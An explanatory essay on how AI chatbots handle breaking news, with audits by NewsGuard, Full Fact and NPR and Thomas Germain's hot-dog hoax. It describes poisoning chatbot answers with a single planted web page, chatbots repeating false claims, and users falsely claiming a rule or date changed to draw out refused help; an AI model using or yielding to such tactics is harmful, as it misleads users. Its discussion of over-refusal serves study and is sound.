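Breaking news starts in a data void, meaning that searches find little about it until reporters and fact-checkers publish. Suppose fact-checkers rebut 5% of false stories within an hour and 60% within a week, and never rebut a true one. If a model gives a story a 50% chance of being true and finds no rebuttal an hour after it appears, it should raise that probability only to about 51%. If it still finds none after a week, it should raise the probability to about 71%.

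NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, audited 11 chatbots in June 2025 and found false information in 94 of 330 answers, or 28%. The false claim the chatbots repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during its war with Israel that month. NewsGuard concluded that language models are especially vulnerable during fast-moving events. A single claim is weak support for that conclusion, but it fits the reasoning above.

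Some voids never fill, because nobody cares enough about the topic to publish a rebuttal.

### A contest that never took place

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing the results of a South Dakota championship he had made up. According to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), the article took him about 20 minutes.

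Germain said on Scientific American's podcast *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims as fact within 24 hours. Claude reportedly did not fall for the hoax. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* notes that the chatbots relied on one page. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that they had little else to use because almost nobody had ever searched for the topic.

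The lack of other coverage was weak evidence that the contest was invented, because a real contest among a few journalists might also have appeared on only one web page. A better clue was that Germain, the supposed winner, had written the page himself. A chatbot could have accurately answered that Germain's own website ranks him first.

Later attempts had mixed results. Germain had also written a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the podcast's host searched for it during the interview, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, repeated his made-up claims. Before that interview, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider had tried to take his title with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion.

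Germain suspects that his claim was by then on more pages than Notopoulos's, including the BBC article in which he revealed the hoax. If he is right, the chatbot treated an article exposing the hoax as support for it. Notopoulos's failure therefore doesn't show that anyone had fixed the problem.

Google has since revised its spam policies to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, although eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a policy is difficult to enforce at the source.

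Germain's hoax shows that getting chatbots to repeat a false claim can take little effort. He chose a topic on which they were likely to fail, so his result isn't a measure of how often they repeat false claims.

### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact began a trial in February 2026 in which its reporters asked chatbots about the claims they were checking. Just before publishing each article, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and up to three Gemini models. They asked again after publication to see whether the article had changed the answers.

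In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. It doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

By a count of Full Fact's lists, 32 of the 39 errors concerned images or video. Many of these involved a fake picture of a real event. For example, most of the models Full Fact asked accepted an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair flight, an incident that had taken place. About ten other errors involved real footage from another time, place or occasion. Four models said that a video of a march in September 2025 showed one in May 2026.

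As with the fake pictures of Nicolás Maduro's capture, a model has to judge the event and the picture separately.

A few of the 39 errors were denials. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Grok invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, corrected it after publication, and then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

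OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used the programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. The use of links could matter a great deal, because a model that cannot open a link has to judge a picture without seeing it. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran those retests after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors.

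### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested how chatbots handle written claims from foreign propaganda (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and collected 180 answers.

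One story was about a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled in June. Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to begin by challenging the claim, analyse the premise or the sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR called an answer that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted it as a failure.

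The AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked the claims most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. NPR also compared chatbots and summaries with ordinary search results, counting only complete failures to challenge a story. By that measure, chatbots failed less often than a first page of search links, and summaries failed more often.

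The test's main weakness is that all 15 stories were false, so it favours a chatbot that denies everything. Some answers did use evidence, such as Gemini's statement that the monastery claim came from a Russian campaign to deflect blame.

### Why the results differ

The two audits differ in at least four ways that could affect the results.

| | Full Fact | NPR |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | A picture or video shows a recent event | A government's enemies did something wrong |
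| Form of the evidence | Mostly images and video | Questions in words |
| Fact check by the auditor | Not yet published at the first question | Already written for every story |
| Age of the claim | Usually still spreading | Up to about seven months |

Each difference probably made NPR's questions easier. A chatbot can search for a written claim by its keywords, but it needs to find the original to trace a picture. Propaganda from a hostile state also follows familiar patterns, and journalists have a reason to rebut it. Because the differences occur together, the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

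The evidence is best for published rebuttals, because Full Fact asked the same question before and after its article appeared. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window gave the right answer afterwards. Errors continued on only five of the 33 items in the first list. Several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, though some answers might have changed anyway.

Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that adding fact checks to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. This can help only with old hoaxes, because neither a new hoax nor its rebuttal will be in the training data.

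### False and genuine changes to rules

Laws, prices and policies change often, and most changes get little coverage, so an invented change can sound ordinary. People have also falsely told models that a date has passed, or that a law or company policy has changed, to make a rule the model normally follows seem out of date. In some cases, models have then given help they would otherwise have refused.

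A model that assumed every claimed change was a trick would miss genuine changes, and chatbots already miss many of them. In a later project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented old policies or figures as current.

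TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the results, gives two examples. On September 15, 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for some asylum seekers as £8.86, although the government had raised it to £9.95 in June 2025. A user who corrected that figure would have been describing a real and recent rule change.

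### Refusing to answer

Chatbots used to avoid many false claims by declining to discuss the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies then updated them to answer more prompts and search the web, which made them more useful but also led them to spread more falsehoods. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, refusals in NewsGuard's audits, which test chatbots with prompts about false claims, fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%.

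The share of remaining answers, which debunked the claim, therefore rose from 51% to 65%. For every 100 prompts, the chatbots gave 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Every prompt concerned a false claim, so the audits measured only the benefit of refusing. In ordinary use, most news questions concern real events, and a chatbot that refuses to answer them does not help the people asking.

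### Requiring independent sources

A developer could instead tell a model to state a new event as fact only if it finds two independent sources for it. This rule would have stopped models from reporting Germain's contest as fact. It would also have helped in FutureBench, where models repeated most of the planted answers about recent events after reading a single unsourced passage.

The rule holds back the most true reports in the first hours after an event. Suppose users bring a model 1,000 reports, of which 950 are true and 50 are false. In the first hour, the model can find a second independent source for 40% of the true reports and 2% of the false ones, so the rule holds back 570 true reports and 49 false ones. By the next day, 90% of the true reports have a second source, and the rule holds back 95 of them. True stories that only one local newspaper covers may never pass.

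Answering "I have found only one report of this" does much less harm than denying the event. The model can also search again when the user comes back the next day.

Several websites can repeat a story that comes from a single source. One of the false stories NPR reported on was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. A network of pro-Russian sites and Russian state media spread it, but they were all repeating one video that impersonated the French magazine Le Point. A model that counted websites would have found plenty of support for the story. It needed to check whether Le Point had published it, and the magazine had not.

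NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned outlets more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. This correlation doesn't show that those outlets caused the failures, since some topics may have had few other sources.

### Naming the source

A model that passes on every report with its source doesn't reject any true news. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT responded that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

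The method fails if the model names the wrong source. Meta AI gave an invented Russian story about the soldiers the authority of a French magazine by attributing it to Le Point. A model can also cite sources that don't support its claims. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found this problem in about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

A warning also has to come early enough for people to read it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation of the story, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. Wack thinks such caveats are better than none but doubts that they excuse several paragraphs of disinformation. Germain similarly says that people rarely click the links in AI answers.

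### Asking for more evidence when mistakes cost more

The right amount of evidence depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If a model wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible, it should act on a report only when:

probability that the report is true > harm of acting on a false report ÷ (harm of acting on a false report + harm of ignoring a true one)

If acting on a false report is 19 times as harmful as ignoring a true one, the threshold for acting on the report is 19/20, or 95%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 99%. In the earlier example, a user's statement and one newspaper article made it 98% likely that Vik was the finance minister. That is enough to address a letter to him if the threshold is 95%, but not enough to send a confidential contract to his office if the threshold is 99%. Another independent article as strong as the first would raise the probability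 above 99.9%.

Ignoring a true report is sometimes more harmful than believing a false one. Suppose a user reads that a shop has recalled its spinach. If eating contaminated spinach is 50 times as harmful as throwing away a good packet, it is better to act on the report whenever the probability that it is true exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The model should therefore suggest not eating the spinach until the user has checked with the shop, even though the model cannot confirm the recall. A developer who required strong evidence for every health claim would delay this warning when it was most useful.

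### Rules that reported news cannot change

A model can believe that a rule has probably changed without having the authority to act on the change. In a hypothetical example, a bank has told its chatbot to refuse transfers above £5,000 until the bank itself changes the limit. A customer says that the government abolished the limit yesterday and pastes in a news article. Even if the article is convincing, the chatbot still can't approve a larger transfer.

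This protects the bank from false news without requiring the model to detect it, but it also blocks honest customers when the news is true. If the government really did abolish the limit and the bank takes three days to update its system, the chatbot will refuse every larger transfer in that time. It can still agree that the law has probably changed, explain that the bank has not yet updated its limit, and pass the request to staff.
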